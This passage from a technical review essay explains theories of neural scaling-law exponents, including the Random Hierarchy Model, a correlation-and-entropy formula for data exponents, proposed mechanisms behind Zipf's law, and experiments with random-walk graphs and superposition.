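A better architecture lowers the constant but not the exponent. If a fifth of skills need ten times as many parameters as the rest, which need C each, the average is 2.8C. With α = 0.22, the reducible loss is then about 25 percent higher at every model size than if every skill needed C.

Merrill and colleagues tested the idea on transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids, each in seven sizes from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The fitted data exponents were similar, between 0.213 and 0.227. The parameter exponents varied more, from 0.183 to 0.252, but the uncertainties were too wide for the differences to be statistically significant. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a clear difference. According to that fit, the transformer needs almost 1.8 times as much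 data to make the data term equally small. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid also needed 35 percent fewer tokens than a comparable transformer to reach the same loss on web text.

The hybrid's advantage is well established, but the explanation for it is less certain. Equal exponents for parameters and data conflict with the quantization model, in which a parameter exponent of 0.22 implies a data exponent of 0.18. Another possible counterexample is a variant of the recurrent layer that should be less expressive but performed about as well as the full version. Merrill and colleagues warn against taking the model's exact coefficients and exponents too seriously.

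The exponent stays the same only because a skill's cost is unrelated to its frequency. Suppose instead that rarer skills cost more, with the k-th taking up a number of parameters proportional to k^γ. The first n skills then need about n^(1+γ) parameters in total, and the parameter exponent becomes

α_N = α/(1+γ)

With γ = 0.5, for instance, the exponent shrinks by a third. An architecture that reduced γ, by making rare skills require fewer resources relative to common ones, would improve the slope as well as the constant.

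## Can exponents be predicted from the statistics of language?

The theories of discrete skills depend on skill frequencies, which nobody can yet measure in real text. Correlations between words are much easier to measure, and a series of papers by the physicists Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and others uses them to explain how fast loss falls with data. The series began with artificial languages simple enough to solve, and in 2026 it produced a formula for real text with no adjustable parameters.

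### A small grammar

Language has parts within parts: a sentence contains phrases, which contain words. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, imitate this with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial languages with randomly chosen rules. In a small example, the top symbols are A, B and C, the hidden middle symbols are p, q and r, and the visible letters are x, y and z. Each symbol expands into one of two equally likely pairs:

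- A → pq or rp; B → qq or pr; C → rq or qp
- p → xy or zz; q → yx or xz; r → zx or yy

Starting from A, one might choose pq, then replace p with xy and q with xz, which gives the string xyxz. Replacing p with zz instead would give zzxz. The pairs xy and zz are synonyms because both stand for p. No pair stands for two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the letters to the starting symbol.

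In general, there are L levels of rules, and each of the v symbols at a level can be replaced by any of m sequences of s symbols. The number of possible strings grows very quickly with L. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, each top symbol can produce 8^7, or about 2.1 million, different strings of eight letters.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to name the top symbol of a string. Two-layer networks needed a roughly fixed share of all possible strings. So did deep networks trained in the kernel-like regime, where features hardly change. Deep networks that learned features needed only about

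n_c m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of top symbols. In the case above, that is 512 examples per top symbol instead of a sizeable part of 2.1 million. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes this gap between deep and shallow networks as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments.

The deep networks succeed even though the target is not smooth, since changing one letter can change the answer. They also don't need the data to lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because with some settings every possible string occurs.

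A network can find the hidden symbols by counting. In the small grammar, a string that begins with xy or zz comes from A or B, equally often, and never from C, while a string that begins with yx comes from B or C. Pairs with the same pattern, such as xy and zz, are synonyms. Once the network treats synonyms as one symbol, it faces the same kind of problem with a string half as long.

With few examples, sampling noise hides these patterns. Each top symbol leads to a given position through m^L sequences of choices, spread over mv possible pairs. Each pair therefore gets m^L/(mv) of these sequences on average, with a random relative variation of √(mv/m^L), which is the signal. Among D training examples, about D/(n_c mv) have a given top symbol and a given pair in that position, so the relative sampling error is √(n_c mv/D). The signal and the sampling error are equal when D = n_c m^L, which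 is the number of examples that the networks needed.

As a check, the researchers built a version of the language in which every pair was equally common under every top symbol. Without correlations between pairs and top symbols to guide learning, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 percent of all strings.

### More data, longer context

Identifying the top symbol produces one large drop in error rather than a power law. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) instead studies predicting the last token of a string from the tokens before it. The useful correlations are then between the last token and earlier ones. They are strongest for tokens that share a parent symbol and weaken by a factor of m for each additional level between the tokens and their closest common ancestor.

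The noise in a correlation estimated from D strings is proportional to 1/√D at every distance. Each further level therefore takes m² times as much data to detect:

D_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f), with f = m/v^(s−1)

Here f is the share of all possible groups of s symbols that the rules allow. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is 1/4, and the thresholds for the first three levels are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million strings. At these thresholds the network can use the previous one, three and seven tokens, respectively. A method that counted whole contexts would need an amount of data that grows exponentially with context length.

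Each level also multiplies the excess loss by about f, because a longer context rules out more candidates for the last token. In this example, 64 times the data cuts the excess loss to a quarter. The general formula is

α_D = ln(1/f)/(2 ln m)

which is 1/3 here. The loss curve is a staircase whose steps follow a power law. Transformers trained on such strings showed steps near the predicted dataset sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context, the later steps disappeared, so the improvement at those steps did come from using more distant tokens.

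They then tried real text, split into single characters. In lines from Shakespeare's plays and in Wikipedia articles, the correlation between characters fell roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. By the noise argument, the usable context should grow as D^(1/2.8), so doubling it should take about seven times the data. As predicted, transformers with short context windows stopped improving at dataset sizes that grew with the window at this rate. In these experiments, the researchers only measured the loss exponent and did not yet predict it.

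### Do rare rules change the exponent?

In the original grammars, all expansions of a symbol are equally likely, whereas word frequencies in real language follow Zipf's law. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made the frequency of each rule at one level proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where k is the rule's rank.

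When the task is to name the top symbol, this turns the single drop into a power law with exponent α/(1+α), the same exponent as for Hutter's learner, which only memorises. The hierarchy determines where the power law begins, at about v m^(L−1) examples. Memorising whole inputs can't explain this result, because any particular string is far too rare.

For next-token prediction, the exponent does not change when some rules are rarer than others. A rule that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data to learn, but this is true at every level, so each level still needs m² times as much data as the one before. Rare rules do change the details of the curve and the loss it approaches. Experiments with four-level transformers confirmed this for rule frequencies ranging from all equal to the extreme where each symbol always uses the same rule.

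This counts against the view that Zipf's law sets the exponent for language models. These grammars contain both frequent and rare rules, and the network learns the frequent ones first, but the hierarchy still determines the exponent. The evidence covers only grammars in which Zipf's law holds at a single level, although the researchers expect the same result when it holds at every level.

### The formula for real text

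The 2026 theory of Cagnetta and colleagues keeps the noise argument and drops the grammar. It needs two measurements from a corpus.

The first is the strength of correlations. For a distance of n tokens, make a table of how much more often each token follows each other token at that distance than chance would produce. The table's largest singular value measures its strongest pattern. Suppose this value falls as n^(−β). An estimate from D tokens has noise proportional to D^(−1/2), so the pattern is detectable only up to the distance n* at which the two are equal:

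n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n. By the modern version of Hilberg's hypothesis, H_n − H_∞ falls as n^(−γ). A model that makes perfect use of the last n* tokens and ignores everything earlier has a loss of H_n at n = n*. Its reducible loss is therefore

L − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

so α_D = γ/(2β). The artificial grammar is a special case. With m = 8, s = 2 and f = 1/4, doubling the distance divides the correlation by 8 and the excess entropy by 4, so β = 3, γ = 2 and the exponent is again 1/3.

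A real model does not use its last n* tokens perfectly. The token at distance n can eventually lower the loss by H_(n−1) − H_n, which is proportional to n^(−γ−1). Suppose that the part of this gain still to be learned shrinks as (D_n/D)^δ once D exceeds the threshold D_n ∝ n^(2β). Adding up the unlearned parts gives

D^(−δ) × Σ_(n≤n*) n^(2βδ−γ−1)

If δ is larger than γ/(2β), the most distant usable tokens dominate the sum. It then grows as (n*)^(2βδ−γ), and the total falls as D^(−γ/(2β)), just like the first term. If δ is smaller, the sum approaches a constant and the total falls only as D^(−δ). The full prediction is therefore

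α_D = the smaller of δ and γ/(2β)

The statistics of the text determine the exponent by themselves only in the first case. Models must learn to use a stretch of context well before they have enough data to extend it much further.

### Measurements and tests

Cagnetta and colleagues applied the theory to two corpora, the children's stories (TinyStories) and the Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They estimated β by counting pairs of tokens, and γ from the loss of trained models at each position. For short contexts, this loss hardly changed as the dataset grew, and different architectures gave nearly the same curve.

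The researchers measured the learning curves by training GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million to 600 million parameters. They tuned the training settings for every dataset size and went through each dataset many times, so that the amount of text was the main limit on performance.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
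| Predicted α_D = γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α_D, eight smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

The predictions are good, and nobody adjusted them to fit the learning curves. For TinyStories, ten times the data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and reduce the reducible loss to about 65 percent of its earlier value. The measured exponents of the two corpora also differ, as they should if the text determines them. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) instead argues for a data exponent of 1/3 regardless of the text.

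The agreement is less precise than the central values suggest. For WikiText, the predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166 means that halving the loss could take from about 65 to 400 times as much data. For TinyStories, including four larger datasets lowers the measured exponent to between 0.149 and 0.175. The researchers expect some flattening there because the usable context approaches the length of the model's window.

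The irreducible loss, H_∞, also complicates the comparison. The researchers fitted both γ and the learning curves with straight lines on logarithmic axes, without subtracting H_∞. The formula still holds, because the slope of the raw loss against D is still the slope of the raw entropy against n, divided by 2β. But 0.185 and 0.141 are slopes of the raw loss, so they understate the exponents of the reducible loss if H_∞ is well above zero.

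A more demanding test uses the loss at each context length separately. Longer contexts have lower final losses but need more data before they help. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss at context length n by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should make the curves of loss against data coincide. For the GPT-2-style models, the curves nearly coincided on both corpora, and the match was visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range.

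For a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, not 0.88. The model's overall learning curve was still compatible with an exponent of 0.185, but the formula gives 0.25 for β = 0.65. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain why the two tests give conflicting results for this architecture.

### How far do the premises hold?

The premise that models learn quickly within the usable context has some direct support. For contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, the researchers measured the loss on datasets at least ten times the threshold size. In every case, the loss approached its limit with an exponent above 0.185. Nobody has shown this for contexts of thousands of tokens. The researchers expect the premise to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would learn to use a long context much too slowly.

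All these tests cover short distances. Even with the largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. At WikiText's measured β of 0.94, 100,000 times the data would extend it more than 400-fold, to a range where the measured exponents may no longer apply. In WikiText, the decay of correlations changes slope at about 32 tokens, and the theory implies that the learning curve should also change slope once the usable context exceeds that distance. The measured β comes from only the six points below it. The estimate of γ for WikiText is weaker still, because only the first three points of the entropy curve had clearly converged.

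Newer measurements extend the entropy premise much further. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much the loss falls when the context doubles from n to 2n. If H_n − H_∞ = Kn^(−γ), this gain is

H_n − H_2n = K(1 − 2^(−γ)) n^(−γ)

The unknown floor cancels, which removes the problem with the raw loss. The experiment used four public models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on long books and scientific documents. The gain followed a power law over a thousandfold range of context lengths, with exponents of 0.27 to 0.36 for books and 0.31 to 0.38 for scientific documents. These values are close to those for TinyStories and WikiText, although the corpora and the units of length differ.

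The exponent also depended on the model used to measure it. On books, Llama 3.1 gave 0.29 with 8 billion parameters and 0.36 with 70 billion. With β fixed at 0.94, that difference would raise the predicted α_D from 0.15 to 0.19. The power law also did not hold for formal languages. In code, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand characters, and in mathematical proofs written in the Lean language it peaked at a few hundred characters before falling. A training mixture with much code may therefore have no single γ to put into the formula.

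*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) instead measured how much earlier text influences a model's predictions. Across ten corpora, this influence fell roughly as the inverse of the distance, with an average exponent of 1.04, or 1.18 when influence was measured in nats. If this influence behaves like the gain from one more token of context, which should fall as n^(−(1+γ)), the exponent of 1.18 corresponds to a γ of about 0.18. That is lower than the other estimates, so the value of γ is less settled than the power-law form of the decay.

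A power law in the entropy also doesn't prove that nested rules caused it. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives one from uncertainty about the grammar. An ideal reader learns more about which rules produced a passage as the passage gets longer, so the reader's predictions slowly improve. The formula for α_D works with either explanation because it uses only the measured decay.

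The assumption that a model can't use a token until its pairwise correlations rise above the noise is false for some networks. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. The artificial grammar also has the same rules at every position, so a convolutional network can learn a rule from the nearest tokens, where correlations are strongest, and use it on distant ones. It then needs only m times as much data for each further level, instead of m² times. This doubles the exponent, from 1/3 to 2/3 when m = 8 and f = 1/4.

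Experiments confirmed the faster rate for several grammars. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position kept up with the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformers' rate, so the convolutional networks' advantage came from sharing weights. Changing the transformers' optimiser shifted their curve without changing its slope.

These convolutional networks had layers matched to the grammar's fixed tree. No network has this advantage on real text, because sentences have trees of varying shape and their rules can depend on context. Still, the result means that γ/(2β) describes a universality class of networks, not a limit on what any learner could achieve with a given corpus. An architecture outside that class might have a larger exponent on the same text.

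## Why would natural data follow power laws?

Many of the theories described so far derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data, whether in the frequencies of skills, the spectrum of a kernel or the correlations between words. A full explanation would also have to account for the power laws in the data.

### The power laws in text and images

The best-known power law in natural data is Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that 0.3 percent of distinct English words make up half of all running text, and that the most frequent words are less frequent than the law predicts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 books. One version, a pure power law, passed a statistical test on just over 40 percent of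 them. Zipf's law is a good rough description of English, but many books deviate from it detectably.

Images also follow a power law. A photograph can be split into waves, from coarse to fine, and the power in these waves falls roughly as the inverse square of their frequency, almost regardless of the photograph's subject.

Correlations in text also fall slowly with distance. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) measured how much information one character carries about another some distance away. This information fell roughly as a power law in English and French text, the notes of a Bach partita, and the human genome. The pattern is separate from Zipf's law, because shuffling all the words in a book leaves their frequencies unchanged but destroys the correlations.

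### Preferential attachment

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that common words become more common because people repeat them. Suppose a writer picks a brand-new word with a small probability q, and otherwise repeats an earlier word, favouring each in proportion to its past use. After t words of text, a word that has occurred c times gains occurrences at an average rate of (1 − q)c/t. If it first appeared at position t₀, it has by now occurred about (t/t₀)^(1−q) times. New words arrive at a steady rate, so a word's rank k is proportional to t₀, and

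frequency ∝ k^(−(1−q))

For q = 0.05 the exponent is 0.95, close to the value of 1 in the original form of Zipf's law.

Udny Yule developed the same mathematics in the 1920s while studying the number of species in a genus. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, considers Yule's process one of the most convincing general mechanisms for power laws. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied it to the web, where pages with many links attract more. Their version gives an exponent of 3 for the distribution of links per page, while the measured exponent is 2.2, but changing one constant in the model removes the discrepancy. For species per genus in flowering plants, Yule's formula gives an exponent of 2.5, and the measured value is 2.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks this agreement is probably luck, because the model ignores extinction.

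The scaling theories require the chance of a new word to fall as the text grows, but in Simon's process it stays at q. A learner that only memorises words, like Hutter's, would therefore eventually stop improving. If the vocabulary instead grows as t^β, as in Heaps' law, the same calculation gives frequencies proportional to k^(−1/β), which is steep enough. However, this derivation assumes a power law from the start, because Heaps' law is one.

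### Efficient coding and random typing

Benoit Mandelbrot explained Zipf's law as the result of efficient communication. With m letters there are about m^L possible words of up to L letters, so the k-th shortest word has about ln k/ln m letters. If effort is proportional to length, the code that conveys the most information per unit of effort gives each word a probability that falls exponentially with its length. An exponential of a logarithm is a power:

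p_k ∝ e^(−λ ln k/ln m) = k^(−λ/ln m)

where λ is the information conveyed per letter. Salge, Ay and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf's Law*, proved a general relationship between the costs of signals and their frequencies in optimal languages, and Zipf's law follows when costs are logarithmic. Efficiency may not be enough by itself, however. In one family of models that balances the effort of speakers and listeners, Zipf's law can appear at the transition between two kinds of code, but *The morphospace of language networks* reports that it is not the most common distribution there.

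The psychologist George Miller pointed out that a monkey at a typewriter would produce much the same law. Suppose the monkey hits the space bar with probability 0.18 and otherwise types one of 26 letters at random. Each extra letter makes a particular word 26/0.82, or about 32, times less likely, while the number of possible words grows 26-fold. A word's frequency therefore falls with its rank k as k^(−1.06).

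Newman notes that word lengths in *Moby Dick* are far from the exponential distribution that the argument requires, since very long words hardly exist. Howes objected in 1968 that Miller had assumed a strict ranking of words by length, according to *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences*.

A power law in word frequencies doesn't guarantee the slow decline in loss seen with real text. The monkey's text obeys Zipf's law, but a language model that read it letter by letter would have only 26 independent probabilities to learn. By the classical formula, the model's excess loss after D characters would be 13/D nats, a power law with exponent 1. After 10,000 characters it would be about 0.001 nats.

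### Hierarchical generation

Lin and Tegmark offer an explanation for the correlations. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. Information about a symbol reaches a later one only through the symbols between them, and it shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so correlations fall exponentially with distance.

A grammar provides shortcuts. Suppose each symbol expands into s others, level after level. Two letters at a distance of τ typically have a common ancestor about log_s τ levels up, so the path between them through the tree has only 2 log_s τ steps. If the shared information shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ) at each step, then

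information ∝ e^(−2λ log_s τ) = τ^(−2λ/ln s)

If s = 2 and each step loses half the information, doubling the distance adds two steps, which leaves a quarter of the information.

In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested the premises on the parse trees of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and then on Wikipedia and Japanese text. The premises failed in all three collections. Information fell as a power law instead of exponentially with the number of steps through the tree. In the newspaper sentences, the distance between words grew only as about the 0.72 power of the number of steps, because English trees lean heavily to one side instead of branching evenly. The contents of two phrases also depended on each other even when the types of both were fixed, which a simple grammar of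 this kind does not allow.

So the grammar of single sentences probably doesn't produce the power law in this way. The hierarchy of paragraphs, sections and chapters still might, but Nakaishi and colleagues say the available collections of annotated texts are too small to test this. The result also makes the evenly branching grammars of Cagnetta and colleagues a less plausible model of syntax, but it doesn't affect their formula for real text, which doesn't assume a grammar.

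### The percolation model

Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* models the space of possible inputs as a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighbouring inputs if the same rule gives the right output for both. Two similar chess positions might share a rule, for example. Linked inputs form clusters, and a network can generalise within a cluster but not between clusters.

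The model assumes that links occur at random, with probability p. Brill's reason is that the format of the input, such as the numbering of tokens or the order of pixels, has no particular relation to the structure of the world. Percolation theory then describes the clusters. Below a critical probability p_c, all of them are finite. Above it, one cluster spans the whole grid and contains most of the linked points. Near p_c, in six or more dimensions, the number of finite clusters of size s is proportional to

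s^(−5/2) e^(−as), with a ∝ (p − p_c)²

At p_c, the exponential factor disappears, leaving a pure power law. The clusters are fractals, irregular shapes that look similar at every magnification, and their intrinsic dimension is 4.

Both the frequency-based theories and the dimension-based ones follow as special cases. Suppose the k-th largest cluster contributes k^(−(1+α)) to the loss, and that devoting n_k parameters to it multiplies this contribution by n_k^(−4/d), as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. An ideal network divides its parameters so that one more would help equally in every cluster it has started to learn. The outcome depends on which is slower, covering a cluster or reaching new ones:

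| Data | Condition | Loss falls as | Corresponding theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many clusters | 4/d much larger than α | N^(−α) | Discrete skills |
| Many clusters | 4/d much smaller than α | N^(−4/d) | Data manifold |
| One dominant cluster | p above p_c | N^(−4/d) | Data manifold |

The exponent for the amount of data is α/(1+α) instead of α, as in the quantization model. But here a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel, so the loss can fall smoothly even on a token that depends on a single skill.

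Brill also derives a value for α, but the derivation appears to contain an error. It takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to the share of data points in clusters at least as large, which falls with cluster size s as s^(−1/2). Cluster size then falls as k^(−2), which gives α = 1 and a data exponent of 0.5. But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(−3/2). With this definition, cluster size falls only as k^(−2/3), most of the data lie in very small clusters, and learning the largest clusters first no longer gives a power law.

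The follow-up paper, *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026), is consistent with the second calculation. It generates cluster sizes with Simon's process, starting a new cluster with probability 1/3 at each step. The formula for word frequencies then gives an exponent of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The table above does not depend on this point, but it does require cluster sizes that fall faster than 1/k, which percolation does not seem to produce.

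Brill tested the predicted loss curves on simulated data. Each dataset had 316 clusters of at least 300 points, and the values to be predicted varied randomly from one linked point to the next. The learner used a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest known example, and was given the cluster each point belonged to. Over 50 random datasets, the median loss matched the predictions for both model size and data. The simulation grew each cluster outward from a starting point, which favours large clusters and builds in the k^(−2) law. The match therefore supports the derivation of loss from cluster sizes, but not the assumed distribution of those sizes. Brill and Carlson trained neural networks on such data to study their internal representations rather than to measure scaling exponents. They also note that the model has no way for features to combine into larger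 wholes, among other omissions.

Another difficulty is that the power law in cluster sizes requires p to be very close to p_c. The largest clusters contain roughly 1/(p − p_c)² points, with the gap measured as a fraction of p_c, so a power law that extends to clusters of a million points needs p to be within about 0.1% of p_c. Nothing in the model pushes p towards p_c, but Brill suggests that people select datasets that are near it. Far below p_c, data look random and a network can only memorise them, while far above it they vary in too many dimensions to learn efficiently. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) presents these regimes as different kinds of dataset. Such selection could plausibly keep p near p_c, but is unlikely to keep it within 0.1%.

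### The analogy with physics

The percolation threshold is a critical point, a parameter value at which the typical size of the structures in a system becomes infinite. Magnets also have one, at a particular temperature. At a critical point, the system is scale-invariant, so it looks statistically the same at every magnification. Changing the unit of measurement therefore only multiplies the distribution of structure sizes by a constant, and only power laws have this property.

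Physicists study critical points by renormalisation, which means repeatedly blurring a system and tracking how its parameters change. In percolation on a sheet of squares, one can merge each block of four squares into one larger square. Slightly below the threshold, the clusters shrink relative to the new squares, and the system moves further from the threshold with every step. Exactly at the threshold, the system stays the same. Repeated merging removes most details of the original grid. Systems that become alike in this process share exponents and form a universality class. The threshold depends on the details of the grid (it is 0.593 for a square grid), but the exponents depend only on the number of dimensions, and they stop changing above six dimensions.

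Some of this carries over to neural networks. Different architectures often have nearly the same exponent, as members of a universality class would, but some changes, such as sharing weights across positions in the artificial grammars, can move a network into another class. The linear theories also use renormalisation to express the effect of limited data as a change in the ridge.

The analogy to critical points is weaker for the data. An experimenter can heat a magnet past its critical temperature and watch the power law disappear, but nobody has identified a parameter of natural text that is at a critical value. Newman considers critical points an unlikely explanation for most observed power laws, because they usually require precise tuning. Universality in physics also means that very different materials share the same few exponents, whereas measured scaling exponents vary between datasets.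 Some researchers do propose a universal exponent for language models. Most theories of neural scaling, however, derive their power law by adding up a ranked list, without any critical point.

Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* that Zipf's law, which once seemed to be evidence of criticality, can arise without any tuning. They considered 100 magnetic spins that do not influence one another but all respond to one hidden, fluctuating field. If the field varies widely enough, the frequencies of the possible spin patterns follow Zipf's law. The result was nearly the same over a hundredfold range in the size of the fluctuations. They found the same law in recordings from a blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron, and a simple simulated neuron given the same visual input reproduced it.

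### Telling the mechanisms apart

Many different processes produce power laws, so the shape of a curve cannot identify its cause. *A Master Equation for Power Laws* (2022) lists at least four kinds of generating process and concludes that critical phenomena cannot account for many of the power laws in nature and society. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) questions whether Zipf's law tells us much about language, since simple random processes also produce it. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* explains that small changes to a mechanism can instead produce a lognormal distribution, which is easy to mistake for a power law.

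More data on word frequencies have not settled why they follow a power law. Mandelbrot and Simon attacked each other's models in a series of papers that ended in 1961 with each still rejecting the other's objections, as PoCS's *Power-Law Mechanisms, Pt. 4* (2020) recounts. Lestrade wrote in *Unzipping Zipf's law* (2017) that the law's origins "remain elusive", and proposed another mechanism based on grammar and meaning. Testing a mechanism's assumptions is more informative than fitting more curves. Random typing and the simple grammars both produce roughly the right curve, but word lengths are evidence against random typing, and parse trees are evidence against the grammars.

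### Covariance and capabilities

A power law in the loss may also reveal little about what a network has learned. The covariance of a dataset records how strongly each pair of its variables varies together, and it determines the spectrum in the simplest linear models. With a power-law covariance, Maloney and colleagues' solvable model follows a clean scaling law even though its data are random numbers, with no objects, facts or grammar. Similarly, random noise with the same covariance as a set of photographs would look like clouds, and a model that filled in its missing pixels could improve along a power law without learning to recognise objects.

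So the right covariance and a suitable target are enough to produce a power law, but not the abilities that make language models useful. Those abilities must depend on structure that covariance doesn't capture, such as how a sentence's meaning depends on word order.

The loss on real text still matters despite this argument. Pairwise statistics can predict a text only up to a point, and a model has to use something more to predict the last line of a proof or a translation. But researchers cannot tell from the slope of the curve when a model starts to do so, so they have to test for particular abilities directly.

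## Can power-law loss arise without power laws in the data?

If a network's architecture or training can produce a power law by itself, the loss should follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with an artificial task.

### Random walks on a random graph

They joined 8,192 points at random with 53,292 lines, so that each point had about 13 neighbours. They then simulated a walker that moves at every step to one of its current point's neighbours, all equally likely. Each point is a token, and a transformer must predict the walker's next position. The statistics of these walks contain no power law. Most points have close to the average number of neighbours, the walker uses all lines equally often, and correlations between its positions fall exponentially with time.

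The loss of two-layer transformers still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The power-law fits had a squared error about 7 times smaller than exponential fits for model size, and 24 times smaller for data.

The law for data is the less surprising of the two, because simple counting also produces one. Suppose a program estimates each move's probability from how often it has occurred. A point with k neighbours has k − 1 unknown probabilities, so by the classical formula its excess loss is (k − 1)/2 divided by the number of visits to it. Averaged over the whole walk, this gives

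(2 × 53,292 − 8,192)/(2D) ≈ 49,000/D nats

or 0.005 nats after 10 million steps. The exponent is 1, as it is for any fixed number of unknowns. The transformers learned more slowly, and needed 2.5 times the data to halve their excess loss where counting needs twice as much.

Theories based on frequency would predict a different curve. All 106,584 possible moves are equally common, so the error of a learner like Hutter's, which only has to see each move once, would fall exponentially. The transformers' power law must therefore have another origin. Barkeshli and colleagues only suggest an explanation for the power law in network size, which is that gradient descent finds good solutions more easily as the network grows. They also note that power laws might develop inside the network during training, but they did not check this.

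They repeated the experiment on other graphs and on sequences increasingly similar to real text:

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 points | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with power-law connections, 8,192 points | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
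| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Giving the graph power-law connections hardly changed the data exponent and made the fit for size slightly worse. So a power law in the data is not necessary for one in the loss. The experiment does much less to explain language's exponents. Predicting a random walk amounts to learning a large table of probabilities, because the next step depends only on the current position. As the sequences became more like real text, the size exponent fell by half, so something in the text does affect it. The random-graph results also depended on a careful search over training settings, while those for text seemed more robust.

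### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each token as a direction in an m-dimensional space, where m is the network's width. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and m is at most a few thousand, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a power law from these overlaps.

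They study a small network that compresses n features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Feature i has a vector W_i with a length of about 1. When only feature j is present, the reconstruction of feature i contains an unwanted contribution W_i·W_j, which adds about (W_i·W_j)² to the squared error. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a typical direction is 1/m. Clever arrangement cannot avoid this. Among ν unit vectors, the largest squared overlap is at least

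(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. The loss from interference is therefore proportional to 1/m, whatever the frequencies of the features.

With weak superposition, the network instead gives perpendicular directions to the m most frequent features and leaves out the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features left out. If frequencies fall as k^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as m^(−α), the same result as in the theories of discrete skills.

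Weight decay controls whether superposition is weak or strong. Shrinking the vectors during training leads to weak superposition, while pushing their lengths towards 1 leads to strong superposition. In experiments with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, strong superposition gave exponents of 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, and it was higher than with strong superposition at the same width.

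The feature frequencies matter again if they fall steeply. Only about m²/2 vectors can have overlaps this small, so the vectors for rarer features must overlap more. In the experiments, the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2α. Liu and colleagues found this rule by observation and cannot fully explain it. If the errors from common and rare features added up, the exponent would be the smaller of the two, because the slower decline would dominate.

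They then examined four public families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of substantial length, which indicates strong superposition, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies fell approximately as 1/k, well within the range where the exponent should be 1. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, but the wider models in these families are also deeper, so it combines the effects of width and depth. The fit also needed a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset.

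### Near-ties between tokens

The last step of a language model, softmax, turns a list of scores, one per token, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argue that softmax and cross-entropy together slow training whenever the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, with most of the weight on one or a few tokens.

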